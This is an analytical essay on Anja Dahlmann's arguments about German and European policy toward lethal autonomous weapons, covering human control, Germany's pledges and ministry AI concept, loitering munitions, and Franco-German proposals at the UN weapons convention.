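# Anja Dahlmann on German and European policy toward lethal autonomous weapons

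## Who Anja Dahlmann is and what she means by human control

Anja Dahlmann is a German political scientist who works on arms control and new military technology. Her main subject is autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. Diplomats usually call them lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). No treaty deals specifically with these weapons. German governments have promised to work toward outlawing them, and Dahlmann has argued since 2019 that Germany cannot keep this promise until it defines what human control over a weapon requires. She has developed her own definition, mostly with co-authors, and bases her criticism of German and European policy on it.

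Since October 2021 Dahlmann has run the Berlin office of IFSH, the Hamburg-based Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy. Before that she worked at the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP), a Berlin research institute for foreign and security policy, where she led a project called the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) and advised the German government and parliament, the Bundestag. She has continued this advisory work, sending a written statement to the Bundestag's disarmament subcommittee in May 2023. She is also writing a doctoral thesis on how international norms develop, with autonomous weapons as its subject.

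The talks she follows take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty restricting or prohibiting weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and since 2017 in a Group of Governmental Experts open to all of them. They decide by consensus, so a few objectors can block a new rule. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions faced this obstacle and concluded their treaties outside the convention. In November 2026, the 128 members could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

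Dahlmann's affiliations with SWP and iPRAW are relevant to weighing her views. The German Foreign Office, which leads the German delegation in Geneva, funded iPRAW. iPRAW's *Focus on National Regulations on LAWS and Military AI* (2021) says that SWP organised the panel from March 2017 as an independent group of experts from several countries, whose findings did not represent any government. The panel was meant to provide the Geneva talks with expertise for "practical and achievable policy initiatives", which may help explain why it focused on a rule that many states could accept.

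Dahlmann also contributes to the FCAS Forum, which deals with the Future Combat Air System, a French, German and Spanish project for a combat aircraft linked with uncrewed systems. The aircraft maker Airbus and the research institute Fraunhofer FKIE created its expert panel to propose ethical and legal limits for the project. On the forum's *Experts panel* page, Dahlmann lists human-machine interaction and human control as her particular interests. She advises on the project and also criticises it in print.

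### Defining the weapon by its functions

Arms control treaties usually cover a specific type of weapon, such as mines, cluster bombs or missiles above a certain range. Dahlmann thinks this cannot work for autonomous weapons. She explains why most fully in *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle* ("Autonomous weapon systems and human control"), a German paper she wrote with Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs (2021) while at SWP. Autonomous functions can appear on very different platforms in the air, on land or at sea, and they can be spread over a network so that one component picks the target and another fires. A ban on a type of vehicle would miss most of these cases.

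Defining these weapons by their technology doesn't work well either, because the technology will change and "artificial intelligence" is itself a vague label. Dahlmann's slides for a 2024 talk, *The Debate on a Regulation of LAWS*, list AI as one enabling technology among others. She also doesn't think it useful to grade weapons by how autonomous they are. In the 2019 study *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, she and Marcel Dickow, then head of SWP's security division, pointed out that assistance systems already carry out important tasks for the operators of remotely controlled machines, which blurs any line between "automated", "semi-autonomous" and "autonomous". They preferred to ask in which functions the machine supports or replaces a person.

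Dahlmann's definition follows that of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which focuses on the "critical functions" of selecting a target and attacking it. This approach has spread. In November 2026, the Bundestag's research service found that no legally binding definition yet existed but that most working definitions relied on functions (*Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme*).

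Her terminology is not entirely consistent. The 2021 paper first defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further human intervention in the critical functions, then as one without human control in those functions, which is different. Some air defence guns fire without further intervention, so they would be autonomous weapons under the ICRC's wording, yet Dahlmann and her co-authors consider many uses of them sufficiently controlled. Her argument is clearest with the ICRC's wording, which leaves open whether a particular autonomous weapon is acceptable.

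### Reasons for control, and two objections

The law of armed conflict contains no express duty of human control, but Dahlmann and colleagues derive one indirectly from its other duties. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, refrain from attacking when the expected harm to civilians outweighs the concrete military advantage, and break off an attack if the target turns out not to be military. These duties require judgement in changing situations. Dahlmann and colleagues hold that machines can collect and prepare information for the person who judges, but lack the necessary grasp of context to judge for themselves.

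That claim describes the machines of 2021, and progress in AI could weaken it. Dahlmann and Dickow's second legal argument does not depend on what machines can do. Even if engineers translated the legal principles into machine rules, humans would remain the subjects of the law, so the decision would still be theirs to make.

Control also matters for accountability. A machine cannot stand trial, and Dahlmann noted in *Challenges of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network, that product liability might not cover every error, although some form of strict liability for dangerous objects could apply. Some legal experts see less of a problem because, under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander always answers for the lawfulness of the weapons use he or she orders, whether or not the weapon is autonomous. According to the 2021 paper, however,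 holding the commander responsible makes sense only if he or she could foresee the weapon's effects. This seems right as far as it goes. It accepts the doctrine but adds a condition that a commander cannot meet without understanding what the weapon will do in a given place.

The ethical argument concerns dignity. A machine does not understand what it means to kill, so a person it selects as a target becomes a data point, a mere object. The 2021 paper adds that somebody should have to bear such a grave decision on their conscience. A utilitarian will answer that only results count, so if autonomous weapons save many lives, the gain justifies the injury to dignity.

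Dahlmann and her co-authors reply to utilitarianism with a conditional argument rather than trying to refute it. German case law tends toward the deontological view, on which some acts are wrong whatever their results. If one follows that view and also accepts that too much automation in target selection violates human dignity, then autonomous weapons are probably not an option for the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces. This is much more cautious than the 2019 study, in which Dahlmann and Dickow wrote that such weapons would violate the victims' dignity and that no technical improvement could change this. The cautious version is easier to defend, but it gives a government with a different legal tradition little reason to agree. It also does not obviously apply to a weapon that shoots only at incoming rockets.

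Her security argument is that an error by autonomous weapons could escalate a crisis before anyone had time to correct it. These weapons react faster than people and must cope with situations nobody planned for, so their behaviour is hard to predict, especially when they meet an opponent's autonomous weapons. Commanders also have reason to avoid such errors, because they need to control the effects of an attack to achieve their mission. Dahlmann and Dickow expect that human control in the targeting process would slow combat and so reduce the danger.

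The 2021 paper asks how a duty of human control would affect Germany's ability to defend itself against an attacker who accepts more automation. It says that Germany needs to discuss this question, and that legal and ethical limits and the possibilities of arms control would still matter in such a case. The paper does not answer the question, which is probably the hardest one for its position.

### Understanding and intervention

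Many governments endorse human control in principle, but some mean very little by it. Dahlmann uses a standard from iPRAW, which built on the ICRC's work. It requires that at least one person understand the situation and be able to intervene. The weapon's designers have to make both possible ("control by design"), and its users have to be able to do both during an operation ("control in use").

In a 2019 statement to the Group of Governmental Experts, iPRAW explained what understanding the situation involves. The operator has to know what is happening around the target, because civilians may enter the area and a combatant may surrender or be too badly wounded to fight. The operator also has to know what mode the weapon is in, to notice a malfunction or a hack before it does catastrophic damage. The operator doesn't need to know the software, but the interface must show why the system produced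 a particular result. When something fails, the system must halt the use of force at once, show what the operator needs to do, and give the operator enough time and information to decide.

Most of these conditions depend on choices that engineers make years before anyone uses the weapon. For example, an operator cannot stop an attack if the interface has no function for doing so. In her statement to the Bundestag, *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle*, Dahlmann (2023) made this point about interfaces and the selection of training data, and concluded that technology is in this sense not neutral. Rules of engagement written after a purchase therefore cannot secure control on their own.

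The standard allows a person to supervise the weapon from a distance rather than steer it by hand. The United States, which prefers the phrase "appropriate human judgment", objects that control, in the sense of direct manual intervention, can get in the way of an operation. This objection has little force against the standard, since it doesn't require such intervention. But merely pressing a button is not enough. Dahlmann and colleagues draw here on Article 36, the campaign group that coined the term "meaningful human control". The group argues that approving an attack on the basis of automatically filtered information is not yet real involvement in the decision.

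### From the open sea to a land border

How much understanding and how much opportunity to intervene are enough? Dahlmann and colleagues think no single answer can fit every operation. They name three factors that determine it:

- the limits set in advance on the target and the duration of the attack
- the surroundings of the target
- the interaction between human and machine

If the limits are loose or the surroundings unpredictable, the interaction has to be closer to compensate. A weapon that operates for days over a large area where an attack could harm civilians needs people who can react to surprises and revise their legal assessment as they go.

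The paper compares a system that intercepts missiles on the open sea with one that stops combatants from crossing a land border, though both might run on much the same technology. At sea the target is a fast object of a known kind, and few civilians are likely to be nearby. The crew can settle most questions before switching the system on, so fairly loose supervision will probably do. At the border the targets are people. Someone who approaches may be a soldier, a farmer or a refugee, and a soldier may give up halfway. No limit set in advance can deal with all of this, so a person has to follow events closely and be able to call off an attack.

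The paper's most instructive case is MANTIS, a German air defence system that protects sites such as military camps against incoming rockets and shells. In one mode it selects and engages targets without human intervention, which makes it an autonomous weapon by the functional definition. The authors nevertheless conclude that in many contexts it remains under sufficient human control, because people have decided beforehand what counts as a target and the system works only within a narrow setting. The definition concerns what happens after activation, while the standard of control also covers people's earlier decisions and where they placed the weapon. The qualification "in many contexts" matters, since the same guns beneath a busy civilian flight path would presumably need closer supervision.

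A small change in the task can also change how much human control is needed. In 2019, iPRAW asked the diplomats to imagine one system that intercepts incoming munitions and another that also fires back at their source. Good design and continued supervision could be enough for interception. A counterattack requires knowing what is at the source, which might be a field or a hospital courtyard, and making a legal judgement before firing.

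This flexibility lets a government that wants to keep a weapon describe the context generously and declare the control sufficient. Dahlmann and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria only approximate human control and are not a final definition. They would put a general requirement into international law and leave the details to non-binding documents such as collections of good practice. The criteria show which questions to ask about a weapon, but someone must still decide which answers are acceptable, and Dahlmann wants the German government to do that for its own forces.

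### Gradual loss of control

Dahlmann and colleagues warn that assistance systems that are unproblematic individually can combine with automated steps in target selection to gradually erode human control. A ban on autonomous weapons could miss this danger, which Dahlmann identifies because she considers the whole decision and not only the final shot.

The clearest example of the process is the US military's targeting cycle, which Dahlmann and Dickow describe in six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose one program searches sensor data for possible targets, another identifies and ranks them, and a third recommends a weapon. An officer then approves the strike. Because no program fires a weapon and a human makes the final decision, the arrangement does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. But the officer chooses among options that software has prepared from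 data it has filtered. Dahlmann and Dickow doubt that people in this position can really understand how the options were produced. People who cannot do so lack the understanding that the standard requires, even if they have a working stop button.

Armed forces can lose human control over weapons without anyone deciding to give it up, because each step in this direction has a sensible reason. A remotely controlled drone usually has to abort its mission when it loses its radio link, which is a reason to let it do more alone. More sensors produce more data than people can handle, so filters become necessary, and as the data grow, the filters determine more of the decision. Faster opponents add to the pressure to automate.

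Technical assistance can also improve human control. iPRAW told the diplomats that new techniques often do this by giving operators more frequent updates and letting them intervene sooner. Critics of Article 36's position add that military decision-makers already receive a great deal of filtered information. Dahlmann and colleagues agree, but deny that this counts against meaningful human control. They do not want to restrict technical support as long as human understanding keeps enough weight, and they ask armed forces to keep checking what role the person still plays. They do not say how much filtering is too much, and it may be impossible to find a general threshold. The Geneva talks are unlikely to set one, since Dahlmann's 2024 slides list decision-support systems among the subjects the talks do not cover.

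## Germany's pledges, its missing national position and its weapons purchases

German governing parties have made promises about autonomous weapons in their coalition agreements since 2013. A coalition agreement is the programme that parties sign before taking office together, and it binds them politically but not legally. In 2013 the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats promised "to work for an international ban on fully automated weapon systems" that exclude people from the decision to use force. According to Dahlmann and Dickow, they also wanted international rules for unmanned systems that were not fully automated. The same parties took a similar position in 2018, but used the more common term "autonomous" and described the weapons as *der Verfügung des Menschen entzogen*, roughly "withdrawn from human command".

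The parties call for an *Ächtung* of these weapons, which English texts translate as either "ban" or "outlawing". Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs pointed out in 2021 that this wording does not necessarily mean a legally binding prohibition. A government could therefore claim to have kept its promise once enough states had condemned the weapons in a joint statement. The pledge is also vague about which weapons it covers. Somebody always buys, programs and launches a weapon, so the pledge's scope depends on how much human involvement is enough to exempt one.

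The 2021 paper describes how this vagueness affected the Bundestag, where a ban had failed to win a majority because several parliamentary groups objected to the lack of a definition and did not want to restrict technical development too early. The authors did, however, see a consensus forming across the groups on human control. They suggested that the next coalition agreement affirm the need for human control over the use of force, either alongside the promise to outlaw autonomous weapons or in place of it, and make this principle a central test for new weapons.

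A new coalition took office in December 2021. In her statement to the Bundestag's disarmament subcommittee in May 2023, Dahlmann said the national guidance for the German delegation in Geneva still consisted of two sentences in the coalition agreement.

The government that followed in 2025 has kept the pledge. In its answer to parliament of 1 April, *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), the Bundesregierung rejected fully autonomous weapons outside human command and said it was working internationally for a *Verbot*, the ordinary German word for a prohibition. *Verbot* is firmer than *Ächtung*, though the government did not specify in the answer what legal form the prohibition should take.

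### A document with three tasks

In 2019 Germany was negotiating about weapons for which it had no working definition. Dahlmann and Dickow also noticed that the defence ministry had left military robotics out of its 2016 White Paper on security policy, although the Bundeswehr was already planning for more automated and partly autonomous systems. They asked the government, above all the Foreign Office and the defence ministry, to write a joint document with three tasks:

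- to settle the questions of definition
- to set a political and legal framework for autonomous functions in the Bundeswehr's own weapons
- to direct and limit military research so that it respects international law and the emerging norm of human control

They argued that the defence ministry needed its own definition because it might one day use such weapons. The Bundestag could then debate the draft and pass a resolution to give its legal principles more weight. Dahlmann (2019) took the request to parliament that November in *Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Sitzung des Unterausschusses Rüstungskontrolle, Nichtverbreitung und Rüstungskontrolle*. She thought such a paper would help German diplomats make coherent contributions in Geneva, with concrete examples.

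By 2023 Dahlmann could point to work on the subject in other countries. The United States had issued a directive on autonomous functions in weapons in 2012 and updated it in 2023, and had also published a political declaration on military AI. France had appointed an ethics commission, which produced a detailed report. In Britain, a House of Lords committee was conducting the country's second inquiry into the subject. Dahlmann said she did not necessarily agree with these documents, but that a parliament, a government and the public can at least take a position on a published text. Her caution was justified, because the United States has a detailed national policy and still opposes a binding treaty.

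Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University Munich, made much the same complaint in an essay for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to the Christian Democrats. He wrote that Germany had nothing comparable to its partners' documents. He thought this was bad for relations with civil society groups, some of whose worries he considered well founded, and for work with allies, who need common standards to develop, test and certify weapons together.

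The 2021 paper partly explains the delay. States disagree about human control and the talks in Geneva are slow, so governments put off setting national policy while they wait for an international rule. But the talks are slow partly because governments have not worked out what they mean by control. Dahlmann in effect advises Germany to settle its own position first, since it can do so without other states' consent.

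### What companies decide

Dahlmann told the subcommittee in 2023 that arms projects with German participation already included autonomous functions, and that the state had so far largely left companies to decide whether and how to design the human role. She did not say that these projects broke the law or that Germany was building weapons beyond human control. She also named no project or company, which makes her claim hard to check. It does fit what she and Dickow reported in 2019, that only the manufacturer's staff were allowed to launch and land the Bundeswehr's leased Heron drone. They expected the armed forces to depend more and more on private expertise.

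In April 2026 the government gave a partial reply in its answer to questions from the AfD, a right-wing opposition party. It said that it influences the training of AI software through its contracts, and that it provides contractually for national security in key technologies. It did not directly answer whether the Bundeswehr demands the source code from manufacturers such as Helsing or Rheinmetall. If contracts do shape the training, companies no longer decide everything alone. But the answer contains no example of a contract clause about the operator's role, which was Dahlmann's concern.

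Dahlmann wanted a broad public debate on these issues and cited the argument over armed drones as a warning. She said that debate had taken ten years and that the defence ministry (BMVg) had mainly led it. The ministry's *Bericht des Bundesministeriums der Verteidigung an den Deutschen Bundestag* (2020), however, summarises a series of events the ministry organised and calls the resulting debate broad and inclusive. The same report sets out the drones' military benefits. An arms control researcher could reasonably object to a weapon's future user leading the debate about it.

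Dahlmann and Dickow also found that the Bundestag had talked almost exclusively about armed drones, leaving little room for debate about autonomy. Supporters of armed drones argued mainly that they would protect German soldiers. In 2018 parliament approved drones capable of carrying weapons, but it remained unclear what this would mean for autonomous functions in the next generation of aircraft.

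Dahlmann wants a debate that is both wider and faster, but one of her suggestions, a strategy paper from the Bundeswehr, would again give the military the first word. She also suggests that the Bundestag take a position, which would balance this. When the AfD asked what the government had learned from the drone debate that could apply to AI, the government replied that the armed forces need AI-supported weapons to defend the country. It did not say how Germany should conduct a debate about such weapons.

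### The defence ministry's AI concept

Germany now has something like the document Dahlmann had asked for. BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), in force since 9 April 2026, sets rules for AI throughout the ministry and the armed forces. The concept can be judged against her requests, but she made them years earlier, so they do not show what she thinks of it.

The concept contains a definition that the ministry agreed with the Foreign Office. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one intended primarily to use lethal force exclusively against people. The system must also, without any human influence or control, perceive its surroundings and its own internal state, assess the situation, decide, act rationally, evaluate and learn. This formally closes the 2019 gap, but the definition is extremely narrow. It excludes any weapon built mainly to destroy tanks, however independently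 it operates, and any weapon that people influence in any way. Dahlmann's functional definition has neither of these limits.

Dahlmann and Dickow had also advised against using words such as "decide" and "evaluate" for machines, because these words describe what people want a machine to do rather than how it works. The ministry's concept opens with a similar warning about "understand" and "learn", but its definition relies on such verbs.

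A prohibition of weapons defined in this way would restrict Germany very little. That need not be a fault if strict rules apply to all other weapons with autonomous functions, so the ministry's conditions for human control are the more important part of the concept. These conditions come from a position Germany shares with France. People must have suitable training and understand how the weapon works, its effects and how it interacts with its surroundings. They must be able to assess and observe its reliability. They set the rules for its use and fix the mission's goal, types of target, duration and area. They test the weapon, review its legality, take responsibility for using it and keep it within a human chain of command.

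Much of the ministry's list matches Dahlmann's standard of understanding and intervention. It includes understanding and the limits on target, time and place, but not the ability to intervene. The ministry introduces the list with "among other things", so it may well expect an abort function in many weapons, though it does not make one a condition of control.

The ministry shares some of Dahlmann's concern about the role of companies. It acknowledges that outside developers make design decisions and says that responsibility must not break down as a result. It wants the AI systems it buys to be validated against NATO's principles for responsible use. It also wants specifications and contracts to include minimum standards for training and testing, and validation by experts who did not take part in the development. These measures provide a real check, but validation mostly tests a design that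 somebody else has already chosen, while Dahlmann wanted the state to define the human role beforehand.

The concept does less to limit research and development. The ministry's guiding idea is to enable the responsible use of AI without substantially restricting or delaying it. The ministry also says that people wrongly equate military AI with lethal autonomous weapons, and it wants to help shape the public discussion by explaining why the Bundeswehr needs AI. This resembles the ministry-led debate Dahlmann warned against.

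So the concept provides much of a national position, mainly on definition and use. But it is an internal regulation approved by the head of the ministry's innovation and cyber department, whereas Dahlmann and Dickow had in mind a joint government strategy with a parliamentary resolution. Seven months after the concept took effect, the legal scholar Christian Marxsen (2026) wrote in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg* that human control still needed to be defined more precisely in the international debate, and he urged Germany to press hard for international regulation.

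### Has Germany loosened its standard?

The ministry writes in the concept that human control is not the same as human interaction, a statement that has attracted particular attention. People should take part in selecting and engaging targets whenever possible, but not every use of a weapon requires it. Less interaction may be enough in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city.

Eckert (2026), in *Autonome Waffen*, an article for the investigative newsroom CORRECTIV, concluded that Germany now interprets human control more broadly than before. He compared its current position with a 2020 answer in which the government said that a human must decide on, control and answer for the use of a weapon, including its limits and conditions. The ministry told Eckert that people still decide whether to use military force, and gave two examples of what a weapon may do after that decision.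 Once a person has released them, a ship's defences may fight off incoming missiles, drones or attack boats on their own. A weapon may also lay down suppressive fire on enemy positions, without further human interaction, to rescue soldiers who have been cut off.

The idea behind the disputed sentence is older than Eckert's comparison suggests. By April 2021, as Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs reported, the German delegation had told the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva that constant physical control was not strictly necessary. It said the operator needed sufficient knowledge of the system, the target's surroundings and how the two affect each other, and had to be able to trust the system to act as intended. How much control was necessary depended on the system's abilities and the context. Dahlmann had told the Bundestag much the same in 2019, so objecting to the distinction itself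 would have been inconsistent with her own position.

Eckert is probably right that the ministry has moved, though the evidence lies less in the sentence he emphasises than in how the ministry now applies it. According to the 2021 paper, the states in Geneva broadly agreed that human influence need not mean direct steering but must at least include some possibility of intervening. The ministry's 2026 list omits this minimum. The example of suppressive fire also goes further than the familiar case of a ship defending itself, because the targets are people. By the factors in the 2021 paper, such a weapon needs closer human involvement than one that intercepts missiles at sea.

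Eckert also asked which steps of an attack a person must decide on. The ministry replied that it could not give a general answer. Dahlmann and her co-authors also say that no single answer fits every operation, so the reply is defensible. But in 2023 she described the task as determining which decisions people have to make in which situation. A government can do that for typical situations without a universal formula, and the ministry's own comparison of sea and city is a start.

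Speed is the main reason for wanting this latitude. The 2021 paper cites a working paper from the German army's development office about the possible need to fight at machine speed, and calls for the Bundeswehr to clarify how this fits with human control. According to the concept, opponents may also hand more and more of the decision to attack to machines, which would make the battlefield faster and deadlier for German soldiers. The ministry therefore wants to keep reviewing its ethical principles and adapt them if necessary, and says it must consider how moral preferences change during crisis and conflict. This means the standard could give way when it matters most. The phrase "whenever possible" has a similar weakness, since it leaves open whether human involvement counts as impossible when it merely takes too long.

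### Loitering munitions and the lost radio link

Germany's purchases of loitering munitions now test its policy. These drones carry a warhead, wait over an area and then dive on a target. In November 2026 the Bundeswehr began trying them out in tactical exercises, and a German tank brigade in Lithuania launched the HX-2, made by the Munich company Helsing. The government said in its April answer that NATO's defence and credible deterrence depend on modern technology, including AI-supported loitering munitions.

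The government also denied that buying loitering munitions conflicts with its position in Geneva. It distinguishes weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. It wants to regulate the second category and prohibit only the third. The purchases are consistent with this position as long as the munitions remain under human control, and whether they do again depends on what control requires.

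The journalist Thomas Wiegold (2026) reports in *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen* that an operator supervises the detection and assignment of targets for the Bundeswehr's munitions, but that the software does much of this work and the operator only confirms its steps. Supervision is harder when an enemy jams the radio link, because the drone may then fly the last stretch to its target on its own, and nobody can call it back.

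The study that the Bundestag's research service completed on 6 November 2026 discusses lost links for autonomous weapons in general. According to the study, human control does not necessarily end when people can no longer intervene. It reports several conditions from the debate. The weapon should attack only a specific target that people identified beforehand, not anything that matches a general profile. It should act alone only in an extremely small area and for an extremely short time. If it leaves the area or runs out of time, it should switch itself off or return safely, and it should behave predictably if a sensor fails.

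Some media presented the study as a warning about the new drones. Wiegold disagrees with that reading and thinks loitering munitions raise comparatively few legal problems. Sauer goes further and says they pose no control problem at all if soldiers use them correctly. Wiegold discloses that he and Sauer present a podcast together, so their opinions are not quite independent. Their view is still plausible for a drone that loses its link after an operator has chosen a particular tank.

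In her 2019 statement, Dahlmann draws a distinction that helps show how far this reassurance extends. Armed forces have long accepted weapons that nobody can recall, such as ballistic and cruise missiles, but a person usually fixes the target before launch. People specify only a class of targets for an autonomous weapon, and the machine picks the individual one, so it would have to make the legal assessment for that attack. A loitering munition can work either way. If it completes an attack on a target that an operator has already selected, it resembles a cruise missile. If it loses its link while still searching and then attacks whatever looks like a tank, the machine has selected the target.

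The study concludes that autonomous functions are not unlawful in themselves and that the law does not prescribe which decisions a person must take part in, provided that the attack complies with humanitarian law. This interpretation leaves the government considerable freedom. Whether the law requires human control is disputed, and Dahlmann explained in 2019 why the answer matters for buying weapons. If the law requires human control, a state may not use a weapon that lacks it. If not, the weapon can pass its legal review as long as soldiers could use it lawfully in at least one situation. The study's interpretation weakens any claim that human control is already a legal duty, but it also gives Germany more reason to settle the matter itself, because existing law will not always determine, for example, whether a German drone may keep looking for targets after its link fails.

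## The Franco-German proposal for a political declaration at the United Nations

Germany worked with France at the CCW to pursue its promise to outlaw autonomous weapons. In November 2017 the two countries gave the Group of Governmental Experts a first concrete proposal for dealing with these weapons. They suggested a political declaration, a joint statement of principles that commits states politically but not legally.

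The parliamentary office for technology assessment describes the proposal in the Bundestag's *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020). France and Germany assumed that lethal autonomous weapons did not exist yet and that states still lacked a full picture of what they would be regulating, so they considered comprehensive rules premature. The German government also believed that the members' positions were too far apart for a ban to succeed. The proposal had four parts:

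- In the declaration, states would affirm that humans continue to make the final decision on lethal force and keep sufficient control over lethal weapons. They would also confirm that humanitarian law applies in full to developing and using autonomous weapons.
- States could voluntarily share good practice in the legal review of new weapons, exchange information and let observers attend demonstrations of future autonomous weapons.
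- As a next step, they would write a code of conduct with politically binding rules for development and use.
- A committee of technical experts would regularly brief the members on new technology.

None of this would have prohibited any weapon. Inviting observers to demonstrations even presupposes that some states will build autonomous weapons, which is odd in a proposal from a government that had promised to outlaw them.

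Most of those who commented in Geneva still welcomed the proposal as a step in the right direction, and many states promised to support it as a middle way. Some delegations and most campaign groups found it too timid. The parliamentary office largely agreed with these critics on the substance, since the declaration mostly repeated the minimum that states had already accepted in the group's reports. This made the declaration easier to sign but meant that few signatories would have had to change anything.

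### Different aims in Berlin and Paris

Dahlmann and Dickow saw diverging positions behind the joint paper. The two governments agreed on human control and on the next step, but differed on where it should lead. Heiko Maas, then Germany's foreign minister, presented the declaration as a stage toward a binding ban, while France had not yet shown openness to legally binding instruments.

In March 2018 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations, criticised Germany for following France, which was reluctant to accept binding rules. *Débat en Allemagne et en Europe sur les « robots tueurs »*, a 2018 commentary from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations, suggests that Germany may have done so because it wanted to be a good partner to France, especially after Donald Trump's election. Germany perhaps also feared restricting its options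 in AI before it had a strategy for the technology. The commentary describes the resulting position as an attempt to please everyone.

In September 2019 the foreign ministers of France, Germany and dozens of other countries endorsed a declaration on autonomous weapons at the United Nations. The declaration was a statement by willing governments, not a decision of all CCW members. Human Rights Watch responded in *killer robots ban treaty only credible solution* (2019) that France, Germany and like-minded countries should now begin negotiating a treaty to ban the weapons.

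Dahlmann disagreed with the campaigners mainly about tactics. Like them, she and Dickow called a global ban on weapons without human control an ethical and legal imperative, but they doubted that the CCW could produce one soon.

### Why Dahlmann supported a declaration

Dahlmann and Dickow based their argument on the CCW's consensus rule. By November 2018, 28 states had called for a ban. Many others were sceptical or opposed any regulation. The opponents of a ban included the United States, Russia, Israel and South Korea, which had the means to develop such weapons and an interest in doing so. A new CCW protocol banning them would have been the most comprehensive result, but Dahlmann and Dickow thought a compromise much more likely. A declaration could establish the principle of human control and describe in some detail how states should implement it.

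They also worried that if the members did not agree within one or two years, supporters of a ban might take the process elsewhere, as had happened with mines and cluster munitions. A treaty concluded that way could still influence the behavior of states that stayed out, but at first it would have no legal effect on them.

Dahlmann and Dickow mention a serious difficulty with this argument only in an endnote. By the end of 2018 the United States had explicitly opposed any political declaration in the CCW. Under the consensus rule, an American refusal would block a declaration just as it would block a treaty. Governments would commit to less in a declaration than in a treaty, so a declaration was probably easier to agree on, but that did not make agreement likely. France and Germany had also not presented a draft by March 2019, so nobody could say exactly what the United States would have had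 to accept.

Dahlmann and Dickow had two reservations of their own. A declaration would, for the time being, leave individual states to make many important decisions with worldwide effects. A government could sign it and then interpret human control as loosely as it liked. The declaration could also end negotiations. Frank Sauer, who attended the talks with a group of academics critical of autonomous weapons, voiced the same fear to the think tank in 2018. He considered the declaration a good first step, but warned that some countries might support it to prevent any further steps.

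In her European Leadership Network commentary, Dahlmann argued that the declaration had to call for further deliberations and reviews, so that states that signed it would have to return to the subject rather than treat it as settled.

This would help prevent a sudden end to the talks, but not loose national interpretations. It also cannot make states agree, because a state that objects to a binding rule can attend every review and still object. Dahlmann and Dickow seem to have recognised this, since they wrote that more political pressure would have to follow a declaration to strengthen the principle of human control.

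### Treaty, deadlock or softer instruments

Two years later the prospects for a treaty had not improved. Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs expected the United States, some other NATO members, Russia and probably China to reject binding rules, and they saw three possibilities for Germany.

It could promote a binding treaty outside the CCW without these states. Dahlmann and her co-authors objected that this would waste the chance to restrain arms competition at least a little through shared norms. The Greens and the Left Party disagreed. *Diplomats vs. Robots* (Rubner, 2020) reports that they called in the Bundestag in 2020 for a ban, outside the CCW if necessary. Supporters of this route argue that a treaty among willing states puts pressure on hesitant states and eventually draws them in.

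Rubner was not convinced, because the main states that make and use cluster munitions had not joined the convention on them, which had 110 parties by then. He also argued that states have broken binding arms control treaties, and that non-binding agreements have sometimes worked and can prepare the way for a treaty or become part of customary law.

The example of cluster munitions shows that the great powers may not join such a treaty. But if Germany joined, it would be bound by the treaty and its government would have to say what it understands by human control, as Dahlmann had been asking it to do since 2019. She and her co-authors did not include this benefit in their assessment of the option.

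They opposed simply accepting the deadlock. Even without a worldwide rule, EU and NATO members need a common understanding of human control for the weapons they develop and the operations they carry out together.

That left softer instruments within the CCW, which they seem to have preferred. Germany could promote non-binding documents, help turn the group's eleven guiding principles of 2019 into more detailed guidance, and act as a mediator. This might keep the United States, Russia and China involved and persuade them to make concessions.

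Their own survey of national positions gives some reason for doubt. Russia accepted human control in principle but wanted each state to work out the details itself, and saw little use in universal standards. The United States rejected the term "human control". The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 states, insisted that declarations and codes of conduct could not replace binding law. A non-binding declaration precise enough to change what armed forces do could therefore meet much the same resistance as a treaty. If it were vague enough for Russia and the United States to accept, it would disappoint most other states.

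In an April 2024 talk, Dahlmann again raised the 2021 paper's idea of putting general rules in binding law and the details in non-binding documents, as "one option". The whole framework would include guiding principles, requirements for the design, development and use of weapons, transparency or verification, reviews, and an advisory board. The reviews are similar to the safeguard she proposed in 2019, and the advisory board is similar to the expert committee in the Franco-German paper.

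This division suits a standard that depends on the context in which a weapon operates. Governments could revise the technical guidance as weapons change without renegotiating the treaty. They would still need everyone's consent to adopt the binding part in the CCW, so the outline does more to improve the content of a possible agreement than to make one more likely.

### The two-tier approach

France and Germany had meanwhile gone further than their first proposal. In their *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021), they asked states to commit not to develop, acquire or use fully autonomous lethal weapons outside human command and control. They also set conditions for other weapons with autonomous functions and kept the expert committee from their 2017 proposal.

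Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) developed this into a two-tier approach. States would outlaw lethal weapons "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command", and regulate other lethal weapons with autonomous functions so that armed forces can use them in accordance with humanitarian law.

The 2017 declaration would only have affirmed human control, whereas the seven states described what such control requires at each stage of a weapon's life. Much of their list matches the conditions in the German defence ministry's AI concept, such as testing, legal review and limits on target, time and place. Commanders and operators must also be able to predict the weapon's behaviour and explain it afterwards. A human must approve any substantial change to the mission during use, and there must be communication links and a way to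 deactivate the weapon. The seven states also wanted procedures for investigating violations and prosecuting those suspected of grave breaches.

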